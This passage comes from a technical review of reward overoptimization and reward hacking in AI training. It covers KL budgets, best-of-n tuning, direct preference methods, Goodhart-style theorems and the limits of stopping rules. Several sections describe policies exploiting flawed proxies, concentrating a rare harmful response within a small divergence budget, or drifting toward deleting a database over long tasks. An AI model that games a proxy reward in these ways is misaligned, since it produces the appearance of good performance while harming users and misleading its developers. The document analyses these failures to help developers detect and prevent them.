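If the true scores have a light tail, a policy with a divergence of 0.0003 nats from the starting one has almost the same average true score, so the proxy gain is nearly all error. If the proxy scores were normal, the gain at that divergence could be at most 0.02 standard deviations.

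In this case, a KL penalty no longer gives training a definite end point, because the penalized objective can grow without limit at any penalty weight. The theorem establishes only that policies with arbitrarily high penalized objectives exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that an ordinary penalty lets both the proxy score and the KL grow, which might still raise true performance. They worry more about a fixed cap on KL, because the policy can then raise its proxy score by making a rare exploit more extreme and stay under the cap by giving up ordinary quality.

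They also study a policy that picks at random among responses with a proxy score above a threshold. If the errors are independent and have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true scores, the average true score returns to the starting policy's as the threshold rises. Any gain is therefore temporary, so it is worth finding a point to stop, but a developer who keeps raising the threshold ends up no worse off than at the start.

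To check whether real reward models give heavy-tailed scores, they tested models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 chatbot responses were approximately normal, but it was less clear whether its scores on random text were. They then searched for text that maximized the larger model's score. A policy that output the best text they found 1% of the time, and otherwise matched the chatbot, would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the chatbot and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, so it can't rule out extreme scores elsewhere.

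If these models are typical, heavy tails don't explain the declines Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues attribute those declines to dependence between error and quality, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails. Limiting the proxy to a fixed range removes the heavy tail but can introduce a new error. Clipped rewards, for example, would penalize a stock-trading agent no more for a very large loss than for a loss at the limit.

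### When best-of-n has a single peak

Khalaf and colleagues look for conditions under which true performance has at most one turning point. For best-of-n, the answer depends on r(u), the average true score of responses at proxy rank u, where the highest proxy score has u = 1. Treating n as continuous, the slope of the true score with respect to n is

∫ r′(u)·(−ln u)·uⁿ du, over u from 0 to 1

If r rises up to some rank u₀ and falls beyond it, increasing n shifts the weight uⁿ from ranks below u₀, where r′ is positive, to ranks above it, where r′ is negative. The slope of the true score in n can therefore change sign only from positive to negative, so the score either rises to one peak and then falls, or falls from the start.

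According to the broader published theorem, there is a single turning point for any bounded true score. The example with the bonus is a counterexample, since it has two turning points even if the true scores are capped at 4. The proof fails because it applies a theorem about a fixed function to a function that changes with n.

Khalaf and colleagues also classify the curves by the slope of r at the lowest and highest ranks. The slope at the highest ranks determines what happens for very large n. If the highest-scoring responses are worse than those just below them, the true score eventually falls. But whether it rises at first depends on the whole ranking, not only on the slope at the lowest ranks.

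A fall in true performance followed by a rise has been called "reward grokking". A patience rule handles this pattern badly because it would stop during the initial fall and keep the starting policy.

### How HedgeTune finds the peak

HedgeTune uses a set of responses that have both proxy and true scores:

1. Compute each response's proxy rank u.
2. Use the true scores to estimate r(u).
3. Find the n that solves ∫ r(u)·(1 + n·ln u)·u^(n−1) du = 0, which is the condition for a turning point.
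4. Round n to the nearest whole number.

In one of their examples, r(u) is proportional to u¹²·(1 − u), which peaks at u ≈ 0.92. The condition for the best n becomes n² = 12 × 13, so n ≈ 12.5, and n = 12 and n = 13 give the same average true score. If the best possible response scores 1, the average true score rises from 0.19 at n = 1 to 0.68 at the peak, then falls to 0.32 at n = 80.

If the curve has several turning points, the equation has several solutions, some of which are low points. A developer with the paired scores can avoid choosing a low point by calculating the whole curve and taking its maximum.

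HedgeTune needs true scores, but not the language model's probabilities. In the main experiment, a gold model scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, about ten million responses, which is more than people could label. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a strong language model as the judge, or a reward model too expensive for everyday use, but either may share the proxy's errors.

The method can also tune soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n responses with probability proportional to e^(b·proxy). The best b is where the average covariance between proxy and true scores, weighted by these probabilities, reaches zero. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) also finds that soft best-of-n reduces overoptimization, especially when the proxy is poor. In a synthetic test by Khalaf and colleagues, the proxy reversed the true order among the top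 5% of responses. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n with a tuned b scored 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n.

They also trained 32 small reward models with different amounts of data, label noise and random seeds. Some of the best-of-n curves rose and then fell, some fell immediately and some rose late, but they don't report how many had each shape.

### Abrupt changes in more capable policies

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained policies on nine flawed proxies in simulators of traffic, epidemic control and insulin dosing, and in the Atari game Riverraid. They varied the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000. True reward fell for five proxies. For four of those, it fell abruptly as the policy's behavior changed, which they call a phase transition.

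In the epidemic simulator, for example, the true reward included public health, the economy and political cost, but the proxy left out political cost. Larger policies learned to impose restrictions before hospitals showed any sign of an outbreak. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but imposing restrictions early had a political cost.

These transitions occur between separately trained policies of different sizes, so they don't show that performance collapses within a single run. They suggest, though, that a training length that was safe for a small policy may be unsafe for a larger one. Gao and colleagues found no such shift between two policy sizes, but those differed only by a factor of five.

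Pan and colleagues also varied training time in Riverraid, using a proxy that penalized jerky movement too little, and true reward rose and then fell. Their summary of the nine proxies lists this one as causing no drop, so their count of five that do cause a drop probably reflects model size alone. In the traffic simulator, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same, so monitoring the proxy reward does not always reveal a decline.

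### Catastrophe in large spaces of outcomes

True performance can also fall far below where it started. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* compares a policy chosen without any information with a highly capable agent that optimizes a reward chosen without any information. The policy, such as an untrained network controlling a robot, mostly does nothing useful or terrible. The agent is much more dangerous because it can bring about an arbitrary outcome, and most arbitrary outcomes are bad.

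The paper's main theorem gives the minimum information about people's preferences that a proxy must contain for full optimization to be safe:

bits ≥ (1/p)·D(V, v)

Here p is the chance that a fully capable agent could bring about the outcome most likely to be attainable. V is the lowest acceptable average true reward, and v is slightly above the average that results from optimizing an uninformed reward. D is the KL divergence, in bits, between two coin flips with probabilities V and v. The factor 1/p appears because the designer fixes the proxy before knowing which outcomes are attainable, so the proxy must identify a safe outcome for every set of circumstances the agent might face.

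With V = 0.5 and v = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. One comparison between two responses supplies at most one bit, so the designer needs at least 2.3 million comparisons, nearly eight times as many as in Aouad and colleagues' largest dataset.

If all policies look equally good before anyone has any information, this theorem and the same paper's result on limited optimization together imply that performance rises and then falls for some proxy with very little information. Performance starts at the uninformed level, goes above it under limited optimization, and ends below the acceptable level under full optimization. The theorems don't determine how many peaks there are or how sudden the fall is.

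Aouad and colleagues' similar model predicts a plateau instead, because an uninformed choice among suitable responses in that model is on average as good as the starting policy. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by contrast, an arbitrary outcome is far worse than the starting point.

Both models also assume that rewards are independent, which can be false when outcomes share features. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* extends its theorem to groups of outcomes with identical rewards and argues that the grouping barely helps, but the argument assumes all outcomes in a group are equally attainable. In practice, an agent that can't reach one safe outcome may well be able to reach a similar one.

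### What language-model training runs show

The language-model experiments in earlier sections contain humps, plateaus and jumps. Standard training produced a hump in Dai and colleagues' test, and cheating jumped in *Steering RL Training*. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak verifier had a hump on HealthBench but a plateau on the panel's score. Wang and colleagues' planted biases led to hacking in most runs, while many of EleutherAI's variations produced it only slowly or not at all without prompting.

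These results don't show how often each shape occurs in general. Most of the researchers wanted to study hacking, so they chose weak verifiers, planted biases or left exploitable tests in place. Declines may be less common with better rewards and more common with longer training. Some experiments also measure hacking rather than true performance, which can keep improving while a policy exploits a minor flaw.

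The apparent shape also depends on the measure, as Mahmoud and colleagues' run shows, and on how often a developer checks performance, since a jump between two checks can look like a steep hump. The evidence therefore favors saving checkpoints often and comparing them on more than one measure, rather than relying on a stopping rule that assumes a particular shape.

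## Does a limit set for one optimizer hold for another?

Finding the peak of true performance requires true scores, which are expensive. A developer who has found the peak once would like to reuse the result as a limit on training steps, KL divergence or proxy score after changing the optimizer or moving to a larger policy. Whether the limit still holds depends on what changed and which of these quantities it applies to.

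### Limits in steps

A step count is the easiest limit to apply, but it transfers least well to other optimizers. In the one-dimensional example from the background section, the design reaches its peak at step 22 with a step size of 0.1. With a step size of 0.2, it peaks at step 11, and stopping at step 22 would give a nearly worthless design. Doubling all the measured scores has the same effect, because the fitted line becomes twice as steep.

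Language-model training usually avoids this second problem because it uses the Adam optimizer, whose updates barely change when the loss is multiplied by a constant. So Gao and colleagues expected that rescaling their reward models' scores would probably not affect their reinforcement learning results. Rescaling the reward can therefore move the stopping point under plain gradient ascent while leaving it in place under Adam.

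Without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The idealized training from the section on changing the objective, in which each step multiplies a response's probability by e^(η·proxy score), gives the same pattern. If the starting policy's proxy scores are normally distributed with standard deviation s, then after T steps

KL = (η·s·T)²/2

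With η·s = 0.01, the policy has moved 2 nats after 200 steps and 8 nats after 400.

A proportional error in the step count therefore does more harm than the same error in a KL budget. On the fitted curve for reinforcement learning, training to twice the optimal KL keeps 92% of the peak gain, but taking twice the optimal number of steps quadruples the KL and keeps 61%. At 2.7 times the optimal number of steps, no gain is left. A strong KL penalty changes this, because KL then levels off and more steps move the policy very little.

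### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

A limit on KL does not depend on step size, but optimizers differ greatly in how much KL they need for the same effect. In best-of-n, KL grows with ln n, so each tenfold increase in n adds only about 2.3 nats. Reinforcement learning builds each update on the last, so its KL can grow much larger. Gao and colleagues found that it needs far more KL than best-of-n both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it.

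A limit set for either method therefore works badly for the other. A budget of 100 nats, which reinforcement learning can easily use, would allow best-of-n about 10⁴⁴ draws per prompt, far too many to act as a limit. Conversely, if a reinforcement learning run peaks at 100 nats and the developer stops it at 6, a sensible budget for best-of-n, the run ends after about a quarter of the steps needed to reach the peak. The fitted curve puts the gain at that point at about 59% of the maximum, though this figure is rough because the curve is unreliable near the start of training.

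The chain rule for KL divergence helps to explain the difference. It splits the divergence from the starting policy into two parts:

KL = (KL between the distributions of proxy scores) + (average KL between responses with the same proxy score)

Best-of-n chooses by proxy score alone, so the second part of its KL divergence is zero. Reinforcement learning changes a network's parameters, which also alters wording, format and other features that don't affect the reward model's score. Suppose the starting policy opens 1% of its responses with a certain phrase, and training raises this to 100% without changing anything else. The KL divergence is then ln 100, or 4.6 nats, the same as for best-of-270. If neither the proxy nor the true objective depends on the phrase, the policy is no better or worse.

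Reinforcement learning may also shift the proxy scores less efficiently, for instance by making them nearly identical across responses. Gao and colleagues did not measure the two parts separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

They did make three comparisons that show which limits carry over.

| Change | Limit that roughly carried over | Limit that did not |
|---|---|---|
| From best-of-n to reinforcement learning | Proxy score | KL |
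| From no KL penalty to a KL penalty | KL | Proxy score |
| From a policy with 1.2 billion parameters to one with 6 billion | KL | Steps |

In the first comparison, the gold score depended on the proxy score in roughly similar ways for reinforcement learning and best-of-n. Reinforcement learning initially needed a larger rise in proxy score to reach the same gold score, but its gold score eventually peaked higher. A developer could use the proxy score at which the gold score peaked under one method as a rough guide for when to stop the other, but not as a precise limit.

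A proxy-score limit set on a run without a KL penalty would stop a penalized run too early, because the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL without changing the gold score. Proxy scores from different reward models also have different zero points and scales, so a developer who retrains the reward model has to recalibrate the limit.

### Best-of-n and exponential tilting

KL limits should carry over better between methods that select responses by proxy score alone. Exponential tilting, which weights each response by e^(b·proxy score), gives the largest possible proxy gain for its KL. If proxy scores are normally distributed, that maximum is √(2·KL) standard deviations, and best-of-n comes close.

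| n | KL, nats | Proxy gain from best-of-n | Largest possible gain at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

Aouad and colleagues compared the two methods in September 2026 and found that their data-size law fitted both about equally well. The share of variation it explained differed by at most one percentage point.

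This is weak evidence about stopping points, because two peaks of equal height can occur at different KL values. The experiment also can't be extended to reinforcement learning, because tilting only reweighted 8,192 sampled responses per prompt, which capped its KL at ln 8,192, or about 9 nats. Aouad and colleagues list tests with trained policies as future work.

Soft best-of-n, which applies the same weights to n sampled responses, connects the two methods. At b = 0 it returns a random response however large n is, and as b grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. A developer who tunes n at one value of b would therefore have to retune it at another.

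The proxy's accuracy also depends on how strongly the policy is optimized. In their analysis of soft best-of-n, Aminian and colleagues measure the proxy's error as

(1/b)·ln(average of e^(b·error²) over the starting policy's responses)

When b is near 0, this measure is close to the ordinary mean squared error, and as b grows it approaches the largest squared error on any response. If a proxy is exactly right except for an error of 3 points on one response in 10,000, its mean squared error is only 0.0009. The measure is 0.59 at b = 1 and 4.4 at b = 2, and its limit is 9. A validation score that justifies light optimization is therefore poor evidence about stronger optimization against the same proxy.

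### Direct preference methods

Methods that train a policy directly on comparisons treat the policy itself as a reward model, with an implicit score for response x of

λ·ln(π(x)/π₀(x))

For each comparison, let z be the implicit score of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The methods that Rafailov and colleagues tested differ in the loss they apply to z:

- Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses ln(1 + e^(−z)), which keeps falling as z grows.
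- Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses (z − 1)², which is lowest at z = 1 and rises on either side.
- Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) uses the larger of 0 and 1 − z, which is zero once z reaches 1.

The experiments tested seven values of λ for each loss and policy size, with one pass over 92,000 comparisons. The measure of quality was how often GPT-4 preferred a policy's summaries to human-written ones on 256 prompts.

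With all three losses, quality rose and then fell as KL increased, and it often peaked very early. With small values of λ, which allow more divergence, quality was best after about a quarter of the pass, or some 23,000 comparisons, and then declined while KL kept rising. Quality was measured only a handful of times in each run, so the true peak may lie somewhat before or after that point.

The curve had the same shape across methods, but the settings did not carry over. At the same λ, the policy with 1 billion parameters reached much higher KL than the larger ones and began to overoptimize almost immediately. IPO generally led to lower KL than the other two losses and seemed less prone to overoptimization, with little or none in the largest policy. Reusing λ with a different loss or policy size would therefore change the divergence and probably the stopping point.

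In these methods, a larger policy is also a larger implicit reward model. The advantage of the larger policies may therefore come from better scoring rather than from how they optimize. This would fit Gao and colleagues' finding that larger reward models allow a larger budget.

The training statistics did not help locate the peak. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking pairs was related to summary quality. For IPO, accuracy was weakly related to summary quality, but the relationship disappeared among policies of the same size.

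Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the fact that the comparisons don't fully determine the policy. In one of their examples, a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contains one vote for A over B and one for B over A. The DPO loss is lowest when training has changed the probabilities of A and B by the same factor, but it doesn't constrain the probability of C, because C appears in no comparison. A policy that splits its probability between A and B can therefore have the same loss as one that almost always chooses C.

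In a small artificial task with a single comparison, all three losses moved a lot of probability to sequences absent from the data. KL does not distinguish this movement from movement toward preferred responses, so two direct methods with equal KL can produce responses of very different quality.

The same hump appeared when they trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on a second preference dataset using DPO and SLiC. They ran only one seed per configuration, and a win rate from 256 prompts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact position of any peak.

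### Larger and more skilled policies

Gao and colleagues compared two policy sizes and found that their gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL, although the larger policy moved less in KL per training step. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same for both. They saw similar results when they repeated the comparison with a much larger reward model.

One proposed explanation is that training on a reward works like Bayesian inference, with the starting policy as the prior. A larger policy would then model the human-written examples it learned from more accurately, without optimizing any harder against the reward model.

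The same view suggests a way for skill to change the stopping point. Consider an exploit that scores Δ points higher than every other response, and suppose the starting policy produces it with probability p. Under the idealized training, the exploit makes up half of all responses after

T = ln((1 − p)/p)/(η·Δ)

steps. With η·Δ = 0.01, this takes about 920 steps if p is 1 in 10,000. If a more skilled policy already finds the exploit 1 time in 100, it takes about 460. The KL needed to produce the exploit every time also falls by half, from 9.2 to 4.6 nats. Both a step limit and a KL budget from the weaker policy would then be too loose.

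But a more skilled policy is also more likely to find an honest solution. If an honest solution earns the same proxy score as the exploit, idealized training raises the probability of both in the same proportion, so their ratio stays constant. A weak policy that starts with an honest solution 1 time in 100,000 and the exploit 1 time in 10,000 ends up exploiting in 91% of its responses. A stronger policy that starts with an honest solution half the time and the exploit 1 time in 100 ends up exploiting in only 2%, even though it was initially 100 times as likely as the weak policy to find the exploit.

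The effect of skill therefore depends on whether the task has an honest solution that the proxy rewards fully, and on whether the policy can find it. This may be one reason Rogero says the evidence is mixed on whether more capable models hack more often. In Pan and colleagues' simulators, where many proxies left out something that mattered, larger policies sometimes earned a lower true reward than smaller ones.

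Gao and colleagues also warn against extrapolating their curves to more capable systems, because they think the fitted laws may not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate the reward model. Their own policies were too weak to do so.

### Small budgets and large changes

Even with the same optimizer and starting policy, two runs with equal KL can behave very differently, because KL is usually averaged over prompts. Suppose the starting policy gives a certain harmful response with probability 1 in 10,000, and the trained policy always gives it on one kind of question that makes up 10% of prompts. The KL is ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats, on those prompts and zero elsewhere, so the average is 0.92 nats. Best-of-6 sampling on every prompt has about the same average KL, although it only picks among six responses from the starting policy.

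| Starting probability of the response | Share of prompts where the policy always gives it | Average KL, nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 0.46 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 0.92 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.09 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.14 |

Gao and colleagues make this point in general terms, noting that small but well-targeted changes could alter behavior substantially within a small KL budget.

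A developer can detect such cases by checking the KL for each prompt instead of only the average. In the example, a tenth of the prompts would stand out at 9.2 nats. Capping the KL on each prompt also helps, but it does not rule out the behavior. With a cap of 2 nats, the policy could still give the harmful response 28% of the time on those questions.

Average KL does limit how much average performance can change. Aminian and colleagues use the bound

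gain ≤ R_max·√(KL/2)

for any true reward between 0 and R_max. The same bound limits a loss. At 0.02 nats, the average reward can rise or fall by at most a tenth of its range. But a tenth of the range is also the effect of complete failure on a tenth of the prompts, so the bound offers little protection where failures are rare and serious.

### Long tasks

In a task with many actions, the divergence over the whole trajectory is the sum of the average divergences at each action, because the environment's probabilities cancel. A policy that drifts by 0.05 nats per action therefore drifts by 10 nats over 200 actions. A developer who reuses a divergence budget from single responses on long tasks has to decide whether it applies to each action or to the whole task.

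A total budget tuned on single responses may be too tight for a long task, where hundreds of small, useful changes add up. A per-action budget can be too loose. Turning one decision from a 1-in-10,000 event into a certainty uses 9.2 nats, which is 0.046 nats per action over 200 actions. A limit of 0.05 nats per action would allow that change even if the decision were to delete a database. Small changes in each action can also lead to very different states, which is the reason for measuring occupancy instead.

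If training has no KL term, nothing in the objective slows this drift, although a developer can still measure KL and use it as a limit. Aouad and colleagues expect long-running agents to make overoptimization worse, but they give no measurements. Their experiments, like those of Gao and colleagues and Rafailov and colleagues, used single responses to prompts, so the KL values at which those curves peaked are a poor basis for a limit on agents that take hundreds of actions.

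## Can a stopping point be chosen with no information about the true objective?

Limits tuned in one setting transfer poorly to another, so a developer with a new task may have little more than a proxy, a learned model and some old logs. If these contain no information about how the true objective behaves once the policy moves beyond the logged behavior, no procedure can reliably find the best stopping point.

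### Two worlds with the same evidence

Suppose a run saves ten checkpoints, and the proxy score rises by 1 at each. The true score starts at 0 and also rises by 1 per checkpoint through checkpoint 4, the last one whose behavior resembles anything in the developer's data. After that, the true score falls by 1 per checkpoint in world A and keeps rising in world B.

Training depends only on the proxy, so it produces the same ten policies in both worlds. The logs, the learned models, their disagreements and their held-out errors are also the same. A stopping rule that uses only these inputs therefore stops at the same checkpoint in both. The best checkpoint is 4 in world A and 10 in world B, so the rule is wrong in at least one of them.

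| Stop at | Proxy score | True score in A | True score in B | Loss in A | Loss in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | −2 | 10 | 6 | 0 |

The two losses add up to at least 6 wherever the rule stops, so at least one of them is 3 or more. Stopping at random doesn't help, because the average losses still add up to at least 6. A larger ensemble or a better critic doesn't help either if it learns from the same data. Moya and colleagues' proof about verifiers uses the same reasoning.

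Measuring the true score once, at checkpoint 5, would distinguish these two worlds, but it would not distinguish B from another world where the true score rises until checkpoint 8 and then falls. After each check, the possible worlds can still diverge at a later checkpoint.

A cautious developer could stop at checkpoint 4, which has the highest guaranteed score, but this choice relies on true scores for the first four checkpoints. Without them, the true score might fall from the first update, so the only safe choice would be not to train.

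### How rare safe proxies are

A developer wouldn't need a stopping rule if raising the proxy could never lower the true return. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) calls such a proxy unhackable. A proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

They illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it prefers a clean attic to a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Any plan this proxy prefers to another cleans at least one more of the two counted rooms, so if only the other plan cleans the kitchen, the two plans can at most be equally valuable.

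This safety disappears if the robot can also clean a room with some probability. Cleaning the attic half the time scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true objective, while cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true objective.

Their Theorem 1 generalizes this. It is the reward counterpart of the background section's theorem on learned dynamics models. It makes the same assumptions about states, actions and policies, and assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action. Under these assumptions, an unhackable proxy either ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same return. This holds even if only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are compared.

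If the set of policies is finite, such as the saved checkpoints of one run, a nontrivial unhackable proxy exists as long as the policies' occupancy measures do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* added this condition, which was missing from the original theorem. The result doesn't help to choose a stopping point, because the proof constructs the proxy from the true reward. The paper also shows that learned dynamics models have no such guarantee, even for finite sets of policies.

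Theorem 1 also gives little information about any particular run. Suppose the angle between the proxy and the true reward is only 1°. The proxy is hackable, but a move that raises the proxy return and lowers the true return must be at more than 89° to the proxy. Such a move raises the proxy return at less than 2% of the fastest possible rate, and steepest ascent would take one only after hitting several constraints.

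For dynamics models, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a condition that rules out large reversals. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and δ is the largest total variation distance between the real and the predicted next state, over every state and action. Then the model and the environment never rank two policies in opposite orders by more than ε each, as long as

1/(1−γ) ≤ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]/2

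With γ = 0.99, returns range from 0 to 100. Ruling out reversals of more than 1 point requires δ to be at most about 0.0001, and for reversals of more than 10 points the limit is about 0.001. Held-out data can't confirm that δ is this small, because δ includes states that nobody has visited.

### Proxies that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the state of the world as a list of attributes, such as a recommendation system's advertising revenue and its users' well-being. True utility rises with every attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes. If optimization converges, it drives every omitted attribute to its lowest possible value, because lowering it frees resources for the attributes in the proxy.

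Their main theorem assumes that, for any chosen level of utility, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or below that level. Under this condition, which they call compactness, fully optimizing any such proxy pushes utility below any given level, provided that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this condition is both too weak and too strong. In one example, true utility is happiness x plus beauty y. Neither can be negative, and resources limit them to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The proxy counts only happiness, so full optimization ends with y = 0 and x ≈ 4.25. The table also gives the point with the highest true utility along the way, assuming that the optimizer uses up spare resources before it gives up any beauty.

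| Start (x, y) | True utility at the start | Best on the path | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6 | 4.25 |

Compactness holds from both starting points, but full optimization makes things worse than at the start only from (3, 3). The condition is too weak because it doesn't guarantee harm when the lower limits are high. If beauty could fall to −10, both runs would end at about −5.7. It is also too strong, since it excludes any utility function with a worst possible value, even though a proxy can fail in those cases too.

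Neth's alternative assumes that some omitted feature starts above its minimum, and that every feasible state where it is at its minimum is worse than the start. Full optimization then ends in a state worse than the start. This is true of (3, 3) but not of (2, 2).

These results all describe the long run. Neth points out that any claim about the short run requires assumptions about the path the optimizer takes. A developer who accepts the theorems therefore knows that a decline is coming but can't use them to predict when.

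### Correcting the proxy along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also let the designer intervene at regular intervals, either by replacing the proxy or by switching the system off. Without further assumptions, the policy with the best worst case is to switch it off immediately. The system could raise an attribute in the proxy by a tiny amount while destroying a huge amount of an omitted one, so running it for any length of time could cause a loss.

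The result improves if the optimizer is efficient, meaning that it lowers omitted attributes only as far as needed to raise the listed ones. The sensitivity of an attribute is the gain in true utility per unit of resources spent on it. If the proxy lists the most sensitive attributes and values them as the true utility does, then any small enough efficient improvement in the proxy also improves true utility. By choosing a new proxy this way after each interval, the designer can keep raising true utility until the most sensitive omitted attribute is as sensitive as a listed one, as long as the system changes the world slowly compared with the time between interventions.

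In Neth's example, a run that has reached happiness 4 and beauty 2 has sensitivities of about 0.09 for happiness and 0.36 for beauty. The designer should switch the proxy to beauty. Efficient optimization then reduces happiness and increases beauty until both are about 3.32, where true utility reaches its maximum of 6.64.

However, computing the sensitivities requires knowing how true utility responds to every attribute. Neth objects that people use proxies because they can't measure this, and suggests "chill optimization", which requires knowing only whether true utility is rising or falling. When it falls, optimization stops and the designer looks for a better proxy. This is early stopping with a patience of one check. It doesn't guarantee any gain, because true utility may fall from the start. Noisy measurements would also trigger false alarms.

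### Where each rule gets its knowledge

Every stopping rule in the earlier sections avoids the two-worlds argument by making an assumption that rules out one of the worlds. The table lists each assumption with an observation that would show it to be false.

| Rule | Source of knowledge about the truth | Observation that would show the assumption false |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on rollout length | Held-out real transitions | The model predicts new transitions from the current policy much worse than held-out ones |
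| Stopping on the proxy gain per unit of occupancy distance | An assumed angle between proxy and true reward | A step that passes the test lowers the true return |
| Divergence budget from a fitted curve | Coefficients from a gold model | People prefer an earlier checkpoint well before the predicted peak, or still prefer later ones well after it |
| Limit on the search for designs | The edge of the dataset | A new design inside the limit measures far below its predicted score |
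| Stopping when a second reward model's score peaks | Held-out labels | On the current policy's responses, the second model agrees with new human comparisons no better than chance |
| Patience rule | Direct checks | Another measure of quality falls while the checked score rises |
| Choosing a checkpoint from logs | Logged rewards, with coverage of the checkpoint's actions | The checkpoint often takes actions that are missing from the log |
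| Penalty on distance from the starting policy | The starting policy's good behavior | The proxy and true scores are poorly correlated on the starting policy's own outputs |

Of these observations, developers can find only missing actions without new measurements, by comparing the checkpoint's choices with the log. This comparison is useful because choosing a checkpoint is, in the worst case, as hard as evaluating one, and coverage is part of what makes it feasible. The other observations require real measurements, usually of the optimized policy's outputs, and by then the policy may already have passed its best point.

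*The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that conclusions about deployed systems are subject to the limits of Gao and colleagues' gold model. A developer who uses people to check the predicted peak is therefore testing both the shape of the curve and whether the gold model resembles people.

Staying close to the starting policy may also not protect against errors that are present from the start, such as a proxy overrating an output that is already common. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares this kind of proxy with one that overrates bad outputs that are initially rare, in a model small enough to compute exactly. The average true reward started at 0.31. With the proxy that overrates rare outputs, optimization within a restricted family of policies ended at 0.60. With the other, a budget of two for moving away from the starting policy was enough to cut the true reward to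 0.04, while the proxy reward reached 0.87.

### How much partial knowledge helps

These worst-case arguments may overstate the difficulty, because they allow any true objective that fits the data, and developers usually know more than that. They choose a proxy because it agreed with the true objective on the cases they checked, which already gives them information about that objective.

A little extra knowledge can let a developer extend a run safely. In the two-worlds example, suppose the developer knows that the gain in true score per checkpoint changes by at most 0.25 from one checkpoint to the next. The last known gain is 1, so the next three are at least 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. This rules out world A and guarantees a true score of at least 5.5 at checkpoint 7, compared with 4 at checkpoint 4. But the guarantee depends on performance changing gradually, and Pan and colleagues found abrupt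 drops between policies of different sizes, which is a reason to doubt that performance always changes gradually.

Knowing how likely each world is also helps. If world A has a probability of 20%, training to the end gives an average true score of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6, compared with 4 from stopping early. With these scores, continuing is better on average whenever A is less likely than B.

The formal results leave room for this reply. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition of unhackability "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable proxy doesn't guarantee hacking. They suggest that future work weight each pair of policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders by how likely training is to encounter it. Laidlaw and colleagues call the definition "clearly too restrictive". *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares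 only the optimized policy and a reference policy, which is enough to determine whether the optimized policy is worse than the reference.

But a developer needs evidence to estimate such probabilities. How often the true objective dropped in Karwowski and colleagues' experiments with random rewards is a poor guide, because a trained reward model makes different errors and a capable optimizer searches for them. Past runs are useful evidence only if the new run resembles them, and a developer can confirm that only by measuring the true objective on the new run.

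Averages also don't show how bad the worst outcome is. In the example, training to the end leaves the true score at −2 in one case out of five. That risk may be acceptable for a draft policy with saved checkpoints, but it probably isn't for a policy that is already controlling insulin doses. In that case, stopping at checkpoint 4 until someone has measured the next step is worthwhile, even though it lowers the average true score by 3.6 points.
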